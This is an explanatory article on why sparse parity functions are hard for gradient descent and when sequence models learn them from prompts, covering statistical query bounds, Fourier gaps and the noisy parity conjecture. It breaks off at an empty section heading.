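# Learning sparse parities by gradient descent and from prompts: why the first is hard, when the second works, and what the difference shows about inductive bias

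## What is a sparse parity, and what are the two ways of learning it?

A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even. A sparse parity depends on only a few of the bits, and a learner has to work out which ones from labelled examples. Learning theorists and cryptographers have studied this problem for decades because it separates the amount of data a problem needs from the amount of computation, which usually go together. A small number of examples is enough to identify the relevant bits, but the number of steps a neural network needs under ordinary training grows steeply with the number of those bits. More recently, researchers have tested whether sequence models can learn sparse parities from examples in a prompt, with mixed results.

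A k-sparse parity labels a string of n bits using only the bits at a hidden set S of k positions, where k is smaller than n. The label is the remainder when the sum of those bits is divided by 2, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, this is exclusive or (XOR). *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. Theorists often write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1 instead. The label is then the product of the k relevant entries, which is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem this way, with every input drawn uniformly at random.

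Suppose n = 5 and S = {2, 4}, and take the input 01101. The second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0, so their sum, and therefore the label, is 1. In signs the input is (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1), and the product of the second and fourth entries is −1, which is the same label. Flipping the fourth bit changes the label, but flipping the fifth does not. Now suppose someone knows that the second bit matters but not that the fourth does. The fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so this person still can't predict the label better than chance. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) makes the general point that the data look like random noise until the learner has the whole set.

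### How many examples are enough

With n = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of positions. The parity of a wrong pair differs from that of the right pair by the parity of the positions they do not share. On a random input, that difference is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a wrong pair gives the correct label exactly half the time. Each random example therefore rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs. One label provides one bit of information, and identifying one pair among 45 takes log₂(45), or about 5.5 bits.

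That figure is a minimum, because different examples sometimes rule out the same pairs. After m random examples, the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit is 44 divided by 2ᵐ, or about 0.7 after six examples and 0.04 after ten. Ten examples therefore identify the right pair at least 95% of the time. For n = 20 and k = 3 there are 1,140 candidates, the minimum is about 10.2 bits, and fifteen examples leave an expected 0.03 wrong sets. The number of examples needed stays small even with vastly more candidates. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses parities of 10 bits out of 100, which gives some 17 trillion possible sets, and 44 bits of information would distinguish them all. In general, the number of examples needed grows like k log n, as Barak and colleagues note.

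### Two classical ways of finding the set

The obvious method is to test every subset against the examples, discarding each one at the first label it fails to reproduce. With 45 candidates and ten examples, this takes at most 450 checks. But for fixed k, the number of candidates grows roughly as n to the power k. A machine that tests a billion subsets a second would get through all 10-bit subsets of 100 positions in about five hours, but would need about eight million years for 1,000 positions.

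Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, avoids the search. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Every labelled example is then a linear equation in these unknowns, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Here are four examples with n = 4:

| Example | Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
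| C | 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| D | 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding A and B cancels the two copies of s₂ and leaves s₁ + s₃ = 0. Adding that to C cancels everything except s₄, so s₄ = 0. Then D gives s₂ = 0, A gives s₁ = 1 and B gives s₃ = 1, so the hidden set is {1, 3}. The number of steps grows only polynomially in n (about n³ for the plain version), whatever k is.

Elimination needs more examples than subset search. Suppose the learner has only A, B and C, and knows that k = 2. Subset search can already find the answer, because {1, 3} is the only pair that fits. Elimination can't, because the single position {2} satisfies the same three equations and the procedure doesn't use k. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* notes that, in general, elimination can return a large set when there are too few equations, even though a small one exists. Elimination needs about n examples,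 although about k log n contain enough information to determine the answer. According to *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015), it was a long-standing open problem whether any fast method can work with close to k log n examples.

A single wrong label can also make elimination give the wrong answer. If the label of B is changed from 1 to 0, the same steps lead to {2, 3, 4}, with no sign of the error. Subset search handles wrong labels better because it can choose the candidate that matches the most labels, but it is still slow. For parities of any size with randomly flipped labels, the one known method that *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) cites runs in time 2 to the power O(n/log n), only slightly faster than exponential.

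### In-weights learning: one hidden set, changing weights

A neural network learns differently from both of these methods. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels. The simplest kind, a feedforward network, forms weighted sums of the input bits, passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function, and combines the results into an output. Gradient descent measures the error with a loss function, computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually averages the gradients over a small group of examples, called a batch, before taking each step.

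In-weights learning applies this procedure to one fixed hidden set S. Barak and colleagues draw S once, then train the network on batches of fresh random inputs labeled using that S. If training succeeds, the final weights encode only that parity, so learning a different one requires a new training run.

### In-context learning: many hidden sets, frozen weights

The second way of learning uses a sequence model. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes a sequence in layers. In each layer, every position collects a weighted average of information from other positions (this is attention) and passes it through a small feedforward network. A recurrent model reads the sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size. State-space models are related to recurrent models, and their new state is a linear function of the old one plus a contribution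 from the current input. In Mamba, the best-known recent example, the coefficients of this update depend on the input.

Such a model can receive a prompt that alternates inputs with their labels and ends with an unlabeled input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) defines in-context learning as the ability to predict the missing label from the examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The paper also sets out the standard recipe for training a model to do this. For each training prompt, a new function is drawn from some class and used to label random inputs, and the model predicts each label from the pairs before it. Gradient descent lowers the average error over all these predictions. In this process, called meta-training, the weights have to encode a procedure for learning functions of that class. Afterwards, the weights stay frozen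 and the model receives new prompts.

For parities, the set S of relevant bits changes from prompt to prompt. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) used n = 10, k = 2 and prompts of 140 examples, far more than either classical method needs. Gradient descent is still used, but at an earlier stage, to train the model that then learns from the prompt.

Park and colleagues trained on 64 prompts per step for up to 500,000 steps, or 32 million prompts in all. There are only 45 possible sets, so in a full run each must have come up about 700,000 times. No prompt states which set it uses, but a model trained this way could in principle do well by recognising which of the 45 familiar parities produced the examples. Testing whether it has learned a more general procedure requires held-out parities, meaning sets that never occur in meta-training.

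The phrase "in-context learner" also covers systems with little in common. Park's models are small networks trained only on synthetic prompts. A large language model is trained mostly on text and code, and if it must answer at once, it has only its fixed stack of layers to turn the examples into a label. A language model that first reasons at length, or writes and runs a program, can carry out subset search or elimination step by step. On the 10-out-of-100 parities, Singhal and colleagues asked three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters for labels directly, with 200 examples in the prompt, and got accuracies between 44% and 50%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy was 100% when GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, could use tools and write candidate programs, and a separate step kept the program that did best on held-out examples. The two tests used different models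 as well as different methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of writing code alone. Still, a report of "in-context learning of parity" should say which kind of system was tested and how it produced its answers.

### Learning a parity is not the same as computing one

A separate body of research on neural networks and parity examines whether an architecture can carry out a known rule on strings of any length. The task, usually written PARITY, is to say whether a whole string contains an odd number of ones. Because k = n, there is no hidden set to find. Only one candidate exists, and the information count from earlier gives log₂(1) = 0 examples.

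*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY and that two layers are enough. The proof of the one-layer limit uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions at which flipping a bit changes the output, averaged over all inputs. PARITY on n bits has average sensitivity n, but the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer can compute grows no faster than about the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors. A k-sparse parity has average sensitivity k however long the string is, so this argument does not rule out one-layer transformers for small fixed k.

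Recurrent models face another obstacle. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, describe a way to compute parity with a single number. The state h starts at 0, stays the same when the next bit is 0, and becomes 1 − h when the next bit is 1, so it always holds the parity so far. But changing h to 1 − h multiplies the old state by −1, and standard Mamba permits only non-negative multipliers. On a long run of ones, its state drifts in one direction or settles, and at finite precision odd and even counts become indistinguishable. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves this for Mamba. The proof is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that Mamba could pick out two relevant bits from a prompt, because the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length in which every bit counts, while the experiment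 used ten bits, only two of which were relevant.

The literature sometimes confuses computing a parity with finding the bits it depends on. Park and colleagues describe their transformers' failure on sparse parity as in line with earlier evidence, including Michael Hahn's 2020 theorem. But that theorem is about computing PARITY on long strings and implies nothing about finding two bits among ten. The word "sparse" adds to the confusion. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) call a function sparse if it is a sum of few parities. By that definition, the parity of the entire string is as sparse as a function can be, because it is a single parity, even though it depends on every bit.

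An architecture that is better at learning sparse parities can be worse at learning the parity of all the bits. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) used ordinary in-weights learning to train transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. When the label was the parity of four hidden bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs memorised the training set and stayed near chance on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled. On strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both tasks.

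## Why does the gradient say so little about which bits matter?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to an average over many inputs. When the label is a sparse parity, this average is almost the same whichever bits are relevant. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and applies to every network architecture.

### Two different parities are uncorrelated

The sign version of the problem is the easiest to use. Its label, χ_S(x), is the product of the relevant bits. The correlation between two functions is the average of their product over all inputs.

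With n = 50, the parities on S = {3, 8, 21} and T = {3, 8, 30} have correlation 0. In their product, the third and eighth entries each appear twice and cancel, leaving x₂₁x₃₀, which averages 0. The same cancellation made a wrong pair right exactly half the time, and it gives correlation 0 for the parities on any two different sets. The correlation of a parity with itself is 1.

So a learner that guesses T has two of the three positions right, but its guess has the same correlation with the labels as a guess with no correct positions. Barak and colleagues point out that a learner that relies on correlations can't distinguish one wrong answer from another.

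### The part of the gradient that depends on S

Let f(x) be the network's output, let w be one of its weights, and let g(x) be the derivative of f(x) with respect to w, which measures how fast the output on x changes as w changes. Write E for the average over all inputs. With the squared loss ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))², the population gradient for w is

E[(f(x) − χ_S(x)) g(x)] = E[f(x) g(x)] − E[χ_S(x) g(x)].

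The first term on the right doesn't involve the labels, so it is the same for every S. All the gradient's information about S is in the second term, the correlation between g and the hidden parity. This correlation is a Fourier coefficient of g. Any function on n bits has one such coefficient, written ĝ(T), for each subset T of the positions.

These coefficients cannot all be large. Subtract from g all of its parity components, each with its own coefficient, and average the square of what is left. The result cannot be negative. Different parities are uncorrelated, so all the cross terms vanish when the square is multiplied out:

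0 ≤ E[(g − Σ ĝ(T) χ_T)²] = E[g²] − Σ ĝ(T)².

The squared coefficients therefore add up to at most E[g²], the average of the squared derivative. For example, the majority function on three bits, which outputs the sign that occurs most often, equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The squares of its four coefficients add up to 1, which is also the function's average square, because its output is always +1 or −1.

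If S is equally likely to be any of the N sets of k positions, the average of ĝ(S)² is at most E[g²]/N. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves the corresponding statement for all the weights together. It shows that the variance of the whole gradient across the possible target functions is at most the average squared size of the network's derivative divided by the number of those functions.

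Their theorem also covers the usual classification losses, which depend on the product of the output and the label. Because a label has only two possible values, any quantity computed from an input and its label can be written as one function of the input plus the label times another function of the input. Averaged over the inputs, the second term is again a correlation, so the same bound applies.

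This argument doesn't depend on how the network computes f. A deeper or wider network has different derivatives, but the squared size of each one is still spread over all the subsets.

### How large the signal is

With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets. The typical signal is the square root of the average squared coefficient, so it is at most 1/√19,600, or 1/140, of the derivative's size (its root mean square). More relevant bits make it shrink quickly:

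| n | k | Possible sets | Typical signal, as a share of the derivative's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1,225 | at most 1/35 |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | at most 1/140 |
| 50 | 5 | 2,118,760 | at most 1/1,456 |
| 100 | 10 | about 17 trillion | at most 1/4,200,000 |

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples. Early in training, when the network's output is close to zero, each example contributes the label times the derivative, and the average over the batch fluctuates by about 1/√B of the derivative's size. For a batch of 32, this noise is 0.18 of that size, about 25 times the signal when n = 50 and k = 3. For a batch of 1,024, it is still more than four times the signal. The noise falls to the size of the signal only at a batch of 19,600, the number of possible sets of three bits.

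A single batch need not be that large, because training takes many steps. If the weights hardly move, the signal points the same way at every step and adds up, while the random errors partly cancel. Detecting the signal then depends roughly on the total number of examples and takes something like 19,600 of them, even though the labels of about 15 examples contain enough information to identify S.

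The bound is an average over S, so some sets can exceed it at a given setting of the weights, but not many. If a coefficient is at least 1/14 of the derivative's size, its square is at least 1/196 of the total, so at most 196 of the 19,600 sets can have a signal that large.

### Learning from averages alone

Michael Kearns used this reasoning to define a class of learning methods long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In his statistical query (SQ) model, published in 1998, a learner never sees an example. It chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of that function to within some tolerance τ. Within that tolerance, the oracle may choose whichever error is least helpful to the learner.

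For sparse parities, this rule gives a lower bound by counting. Suppose the oracle answers as if the labels were random whenever the tolerance allows it. By the sum of squares above, a query can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities, so each uninformative answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With n = 50, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, that is 100 candidates per query, so a learner needs about 196 queries to narrow the 19,600 candidates to one.

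Barak and colleagues state the general bound that the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least of order nᵏ. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so this quantity is roughly the total number of examples a learner would use if it drew a fresh batch for every query. Exhaustive search comes close to the bound. The learner can ask for the correlation of the labels with each candidate parity, and because this is 1 for the correct parity and 0 for the others, even a crude estimate is enough to tell them apart.

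Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, trace the general form of this result to Kearns and to a 1994 paper by Avrim Blum and co-authors. The result relies on the statistical dimension of a class, which is the largest number of its functions that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. When this dimension is large, the learner needs either many queries or very accurate answers. The k-sparse parities are exactly uncorrelated, so their statistical dimension equals the number of possible sets S. If S can have any size, there are 2ⁿ such sets.

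Correlational statistical query (CSQ) learners are more restricted because they can query only correlations between the label and a function of the input. With the squared loss, the label enters the gradient only through such a correlation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats noisy gradient descent as a CSQ method. For parities on uniform inputs, this restriction does not weaken the learner. Any query splits into a part without the label, whose average the learner can compute without data, and a correlation with the label, which is the only part that depends on S. The lower bound of order nᵏ therefore holds for both kinds of learner. The two models can differ when labels take more than two values.

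### From one gradient to a whole training run

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested how a weak signal affects training in practice. They drew a random subset of n bits, of any size, and trained a network on its parity. The network had one hidden layer of 10n units, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing in reasonable time. With 2³⁰ possible subsets, the typical signal is at most 1/32,768 of the derivative's size.

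Even if the signal is tiny at every point, training might still succeed, because many small differences could add up or a specially designed network could amplify them. Abbe and Sandon rule this out for gradient descent with a little random noise added to the weights at each step. They compare two runs from the same starting weights, one with parity labels and one with coin-flip labels, which no learner can predict better than chance. If the noise hides the difference between the runs at every step, their final weights have nearly the same distribution, so the first run can't do much better than chance either.

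In their general theorem, the accuracy after training is at most

½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^¼.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the batch size, and J is the sum of the sizes of all the gradient steps in the run with random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from the class. Two k-sparse parities have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so C is one divided by the number of sets.

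The formula is weak for small problems. With n = 50, k = 3 and an unlimited batch, the last factor is about 1/12, so the theorem rules out perfect accuracy only if J is less than about six times σ. The formula is more useful for showing how difficulty scales with n. If the size of the network, the number of steps and the other settings grow only polynomially with n, and the noise shrinks no faster than polynomially, Abbe and Sandon show that full gradient descent can learn a random k-sparse parity if and only if k stays constant as n grows. The problem is hard in the sense that the exponent increases with k. For k = 3 the computation needed is still polynomial in n, and none of these theorems rules out a network learning the parity of three bits.

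A much stronger result holds when S can be any subset. For large enough n, a network of polynomial size trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps cannot beat chance by more than 2^(−n/10), provided that the learning rate and gradients are similarly limited and the weights receive noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10). At n = 1,000, this means about 10³⁰ steps and noise with a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The labels are all correct, and Gaussian elimination would easily find S from the same labels.

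The theorem requires some noise because, as Abbe and Sandon explain, a designer could otherwise start parts of the network balanced at a point where the slightest early change grows over time.

### Flat ground instead of traps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that their training failures came from getting stuck in a local minimum, a common explanation for such failures. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although better settings exist elsewhere. A recent result makes their point precise for one family of models.

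Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These models combine their inputs step by step along a tree, and each node applies an adjustable map that is linear in each input separately. A node can compute XOR, so a tree of XOR nodes computes a parity. Kearns's theorem therefore implies that this class of models is hard for SQ learners.

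The paper proves that when these models can represent the target function, a local minimum is a global minimum if its weights have the smallest possible sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. Idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, keeps the weights in this condition if they start in it. Even without the condition, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any imperfect setting to a better one.

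So some path always lowers the loss, but it may be extremely flat. For the parity of all n bits, the paper examines the point where every weight is ½ and the model gives "odd" and "even" the same score on every input. Near this point, moving the weights by a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With n = 64 and r = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻³³ times the constant, which may depend on n.

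This fits the gradient calculation, because a gradient that hardly depends on S gives the learner almost no slope to follow. But it doesn't yet fully explain the hardness. The paper proves that one very flat point exists and suggests that such points slow training, but it doesn't prove how long gradient descent would spend there. The flat point is also for the full parity, not a sparse one, and the family leaves out standard networks, some of which do have bad local minima. The result does show that the absence of bad local minima doesn't guarantee fast learning.

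### Uniform inputs and a random set

The average of x₂₁x₃₀ was zero in the derivation because the inputs were uniform. Now suppose the bits are still independent but each has an average of ½, so +1 comes up three times as often as −1. With k = 3, the average product of the label and a relevant bit is ½ × ½, or 0.25, because the bit times itself is 1 and only the other two relevant bits remain. For an irrelevant bit, all four factors remain and the average is (½)⁴, or about 0.06. The learner can therefore identify each relevant bit from its correlation with the label. Barak and colleagues list several studies in which favourable input distributions allow networks to learn parities efficiently.

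The other assumption is that S is drawn at random, after the network and its starting weights have been chosen. Without some such assumption the argument fails, because a designer who knows S can build the answer into the starting weights. When the starting weights are random, symmetry can often replace the assumption that S is random. If the starting distribution treats all input positions alike, renumbering the positions does not change the network's average performance. A network that fails on a random set of three positions therefore also fails, on average over its starting weights, on {1, 2, 3}.

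This symmetry argument doesn't apply to the parity of all n bits, because only one subset contains every bit and there is nothing to average over. Some models do learn this function, such as the LSTMs that easily learned the parity of 40 bits in experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Standard feedforward networks still fail on it, and the SQ bound can't explain why. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give an explanation for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

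The derivative of a ReLU unit contains a threshold function, which is 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it isn't. If all the weights are equal, this threshold is a majority vote, and its correlation with the full parity of n bits can be as large as about 1/√n. But training starts from random weights, and Shoshani and Shamir prove that when these are Gaussian and no constant is added to the sum, the threshold's average squared correlation with the parity of any fixed set of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4).

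Their proof writes the square as a product over two independent inputs and uses the probability that both fall on the positive side of the threshold. That probability depends only on how similar the inputs are, and it expands into powers of their similarity. A power lower than k can't contain all k relevant positions, so its average against the parity is zero. Only powers of k or higher remain, and they contribute very little.

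They conclude that training with Gaussian noise, and with minus the correlation between output and label as the loss, achieves almost nothing unless some setting, such as the number of steps, is exponentially large in k. A network with k + 1 hidden units could represent the parity exactly, so the failure comes from training. But the constants are so large that, for a million steps, the stated probability of failure is above zero only when k is at least 249. Even for a single step, k must be at least 20, so the theorem gives no information about parities of three or four bits.

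Any result about a single fixed function must be specific to a network and a training method in this way. Shoshani and Shamir mention earlier work by Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera in which a network with an unusual activation function and whole-number starting weights does make some progress on parities.

### How precise gradients get around the bound

Gaussian elimination isn't an SQ method, because it adds up individual equations and so needs the examples themselves. A gradient computed from a single example can contain all of that example. Abbe and Sandon use this to prove a converse to their hardness theorem, showing that training with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities of any size.

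The network in this proof works like a computer, with some parts carrying out the steps of the algorithm and others serving as memory. The designer arranges the weights so that each gradient update writes the right information into memory and leaves the rest of the network intact. The starting weights don't depend on S, and the construction still works with a small amount of noise. No one would train a network this way in practice, and the result doesn't suggest that a standard network would learn elimination from ordinary training.

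In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) work out when larger batches allow the same trick. They assume the computer limits each gradient to values between −1 and 1 and rounds it to multiples of ρ. If the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), a specially built network can still imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², and the network and number of steps are polynomial in n, gradient descent can do no more than an SQ learner. The answer between these limits is unknown.

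The intuition for the lower limit is that in a batch of b examples, the share with some property is a multiple of 1/b, so a gradient more precise than that reveals the exact count. Abbe and colleagues use a series of such counts to reconstruct a complete labelled example. With ρ = 1/1,024, this works for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the SQ limit applies only to batches well above a million. Many ordinary training runs use batches too small for the SQ theorem to cover. If they behave as the theorem predicts, that is because standard networks don't exploit the extra precision, which no general theorem guarantees.

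Tighter restrictions make parities hard to learn again, even with one example per step. Abbe and Sandon prove that learning fails on parities of any size when both the starting weights and the updates are noisy enough, or when the weights have low precision and each step may change only a few of them. Ran Raz showed in 2016 that any learner that reads examples one by one needs either memory that grows as n² or exponentially many examples to learn a parity of unknown size. Elimination stores n equations, which takes about n² bits, so its memory use is close to the minimum.

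### Parities with noisy labels

Precise access to individual examples is much less useful once some labels are wrong. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80% of its former size, so a method based on averages needs only slightly more data. But elimination needs about n correct equations. For n = 50, a random group of 50 examples is free of errors about once in 194 attempts, so a learner could keep drawing groups and check each answer against further data. For n = 500, the chance that a group of 500 is free of errors is about 10⁻²³.

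Noise therefore rules out the one fast method that works on parities of every size. Barak and colleagues report a common belief that there is no other, and that any algorithm for noisy k-sparse parity needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. This is thought to hold even if the share of flipped labels shrinks slowly as n grows. Michael Alekhnovich first stated the conjecture explicitly in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it. The conjecture allows methods faster than trying every subset, as long as the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

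No one has proved the conjecture that noisy parity is hard for growing k. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is a major open problem. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, a fast algorithm could find the set of bits whose parity agrees with the most labels. The lower bounds for SQ learners and noisy gradient descent don't depend on the conjecture. They are theorems about particular kinds of learner, so they would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for noisy parity.

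The evidence for the conjecture is mostly that many capable people have failed to find a fast algorithm. A result from late 2026 gives some reason for caution about such evidence. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found an attack on lattice-based encryption, which experts had thought safe even from quantum computers, and that three independent researchers confirmed the finding. The attack is theoretical and poses no immediate risk to the public. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes it as a new way to solve a mathematical problem related to two forms of post-quantum encryption.

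Lattice encryption commonly relies on learning with errors, a problem closely related to noisy parity. Both problems hide a secret in linear equations that contain errors, but learning with errors uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, and its errors are small shifts instead of flipped bits. An attack that uses this structure need not work modulo 2, so the lattice result doesn't by itself refute the noisy parity conjecture. It does show that a problem of this type can have a weakness that experts miss for years.

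## How do ordinary networks still manage to learn small parities?

A lower bound of order nᵏ does not rule out learning in practice when n and k are small. For n = 30 and k = 3, nᵏ is only 27,000. But the bound just limits how fast a learner can be, and gradient descent on a standard network could still be far slower or never find the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues trained about 100 million networks, most of them small, to test whether gradient descent learns small parities in practice.

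The experiments tested 15 network configurations on a full grid of settings, which combined n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4, batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. Six configurations had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, either ReLUs or units that raise their weighted sum to the power k. Eight used zigzag or wavy activations, which let a single unit represent a whole parity. The last, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums together.

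A run succeeded if the network labelled all of 8,192 test inputs correctly within 100,000 steps. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave at least five successes in 25 runs. This is a weak criterion, but training was much more reliable with larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k.

Three other configurations were more fragile. Two were networks with only k hidden units, just enough to represent the parity, and the third was a small transformer. All three needed batches of at least 16. The transformer also needed Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, because plain gradient descent worked only on a few very small problems.

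### One unit and its first gradient

A single ReLU unit can't represent a parity, but its first gradient can already reveal which bits matter. Suppose all n of its weights start at 1 and the loss is minus the correlation between output and label. The derivative of the output with respect to weight i is xᵢh(x), where h(x) is 1 if the inputs add up to more than zero and 0 if they don't. One step of gradient descent therefore moves weight i in proportion to

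E[χ_S(x) xᵢ h(x)].

Suppose n = 5 and S = {2, 4}. For the relevant weight i = 2, the factor x₂ appears twice and cancels, leaving the correlation of h with x₄. For the irrelevant weight i = 1, nothing cancels, leaving the correlation of h with x₁x₂x₄. In general, the gradient is a Fourier coefficient of h for k − 1 bits on a relevant weight and for k + 1 bits on an irrelevant one.

These coefficients differ in size because h is ½ plus half the majority function, and the majority of five bits has a coefficient of 3/8 for each single bit and −1/8 for each set of three. So the two relevant weights move up by 3/16 of the learning rate, while the three irrelevant weights move down by 1/16 of it.

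Barak and colleagues call such a difference a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at S if the absolute value of its coefficient is at least γ larger for every set made by removing one bit from S than for any set made by adding one. For the majority function with n odd and k even, the absolute value is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large for the smaller sets as for the larger ones. With n = 51 and k = 4, the ratio is almost 16.

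Both gradients are still tiny (about 0.0011 and 0.00007 in that case), as the sum-of-squares argument implies. Each example contributes 0, +1 or −1 to the average, so reducing the noise to the size of the larger gradient would take a batch of about 380,000 examples, and reliably picking out all four relevant weights would take several times more. For comparison, there are about 250,000 possible sets. In general, this method needs on the order of n^(k − 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Each example contributes to n derivatives, so the total computation is again of order nᵏ.

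The calculation works only for even k. Flipping every input bit flips the majority but not the parity of an even number of bits, so the two are uncorrelated. If k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so the gradient is zero on every weight. A bias, which is a constant added to the weighted sum, breaks this symmetry. Some of Barak and colleagues' set-ups failed for odd k without a bias.

### From one unit to a trained network

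For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can use this first gradient to learn the full parity. The starting weights are random signs. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, erases them during the first update and leaves each hidden unit with a multiple of its gradient. In some units, the weights on the relevant bits are then nearly equal and all the others are close to zero, so these units respond to the sum of the relevant bits. The parity is a zigzag function of that sum, and a few such units with different biases can reproduce it. From the second step on, only the output weights change, and training them is an easy problem with no bad local minima. The number of hidden units depends on k and the target error but not on n.

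The proof needs a batch of order nᵏ, up to logarithmic factors, so that the first step separates the relevant bits from the rest. The experiments also succeeded with one example per step, and with uniform or Gaussian starting weights. To see whether the same mechanism could explain this, Barak and colleagues calculated exact gradients for n = 15 over all 32,768 inputs. Random uniform and Gaussian weights often had a gap about as large as the majority function's. For a unit with a sine-wave response, the gap started somewhat smaller and grew during training. These results make the explanation plausible well beyond the proven case, but nobody has shown that it holds for every network in the experiments.

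Small batches raise a further difficulty, because their weak signals add up only while the weights hardly move, and in practice the weights drift. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, make the same point about their own extension of the Fourier-gap argument. Barak and colleagues found that, at a constant learning rate, the exponent in the number of steps got worse as n increased, so the favourable scaling on small problems did not continue indefinitely. They suspect that drift is the reason.

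A second hidden layer can also provide a gradient signal that one layer lacks. If every unit squares its weighted sum, a network with one hidden layer can't represent the parity of more than two bits, and its gradient for a four-bit parity is exactly zero. Two such layers can compute a parity of parities. When they train together, the first layer's gradient includes factors from the second, which can restore the missing correlation. Barak and colleagues trained such networks with n up to 30 and k up to 4, and all ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps.

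### Evidence against random search

A training curve for a sparse parity usually stays near 50% accuracy for a long time and then jumps to 100%. A random search would produce the same pattern, since it makes no progress until it happens to find the right set of input bits. If gradient descent were only searching at random, the Fourier gap would be irrelevant.

The timing of successful runs counts against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one. If half of all searches finish within some time, about 7% should finish within a tenth of that time, or about 70,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none succeeded close to the start.

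They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights, using different random examples each time. These runs took similar amounts of time, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. This is what we would expect if progress builds on the initial gradient. If training were a random search driven by noise in the batches, the examples should have mattered more.

Training time also depended on k, although nothing in most of these networks favours functions of few bits. The probability that random weights come close to a solution shrinks exponentially in n, so blind search over weights would take exponentially long even for k = 2. Searching only sets of exactly k positions would be faster, but the network would need some way to restrict the search to those sets.

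The networks also can't be carrying out Gaussian elimination, because they can learn from noisy labels. With n = 50 and k = 3, a network of 100 ReLU units learned the parity even when 49% of the labels were flipped, a noise level at which elimination fails. Averaging still works at that level but needs roughly 2,500 times more examples than with clean labels. Consistent with this, training took much longer, especially with small batches.

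### Steady growth behind a flat curve

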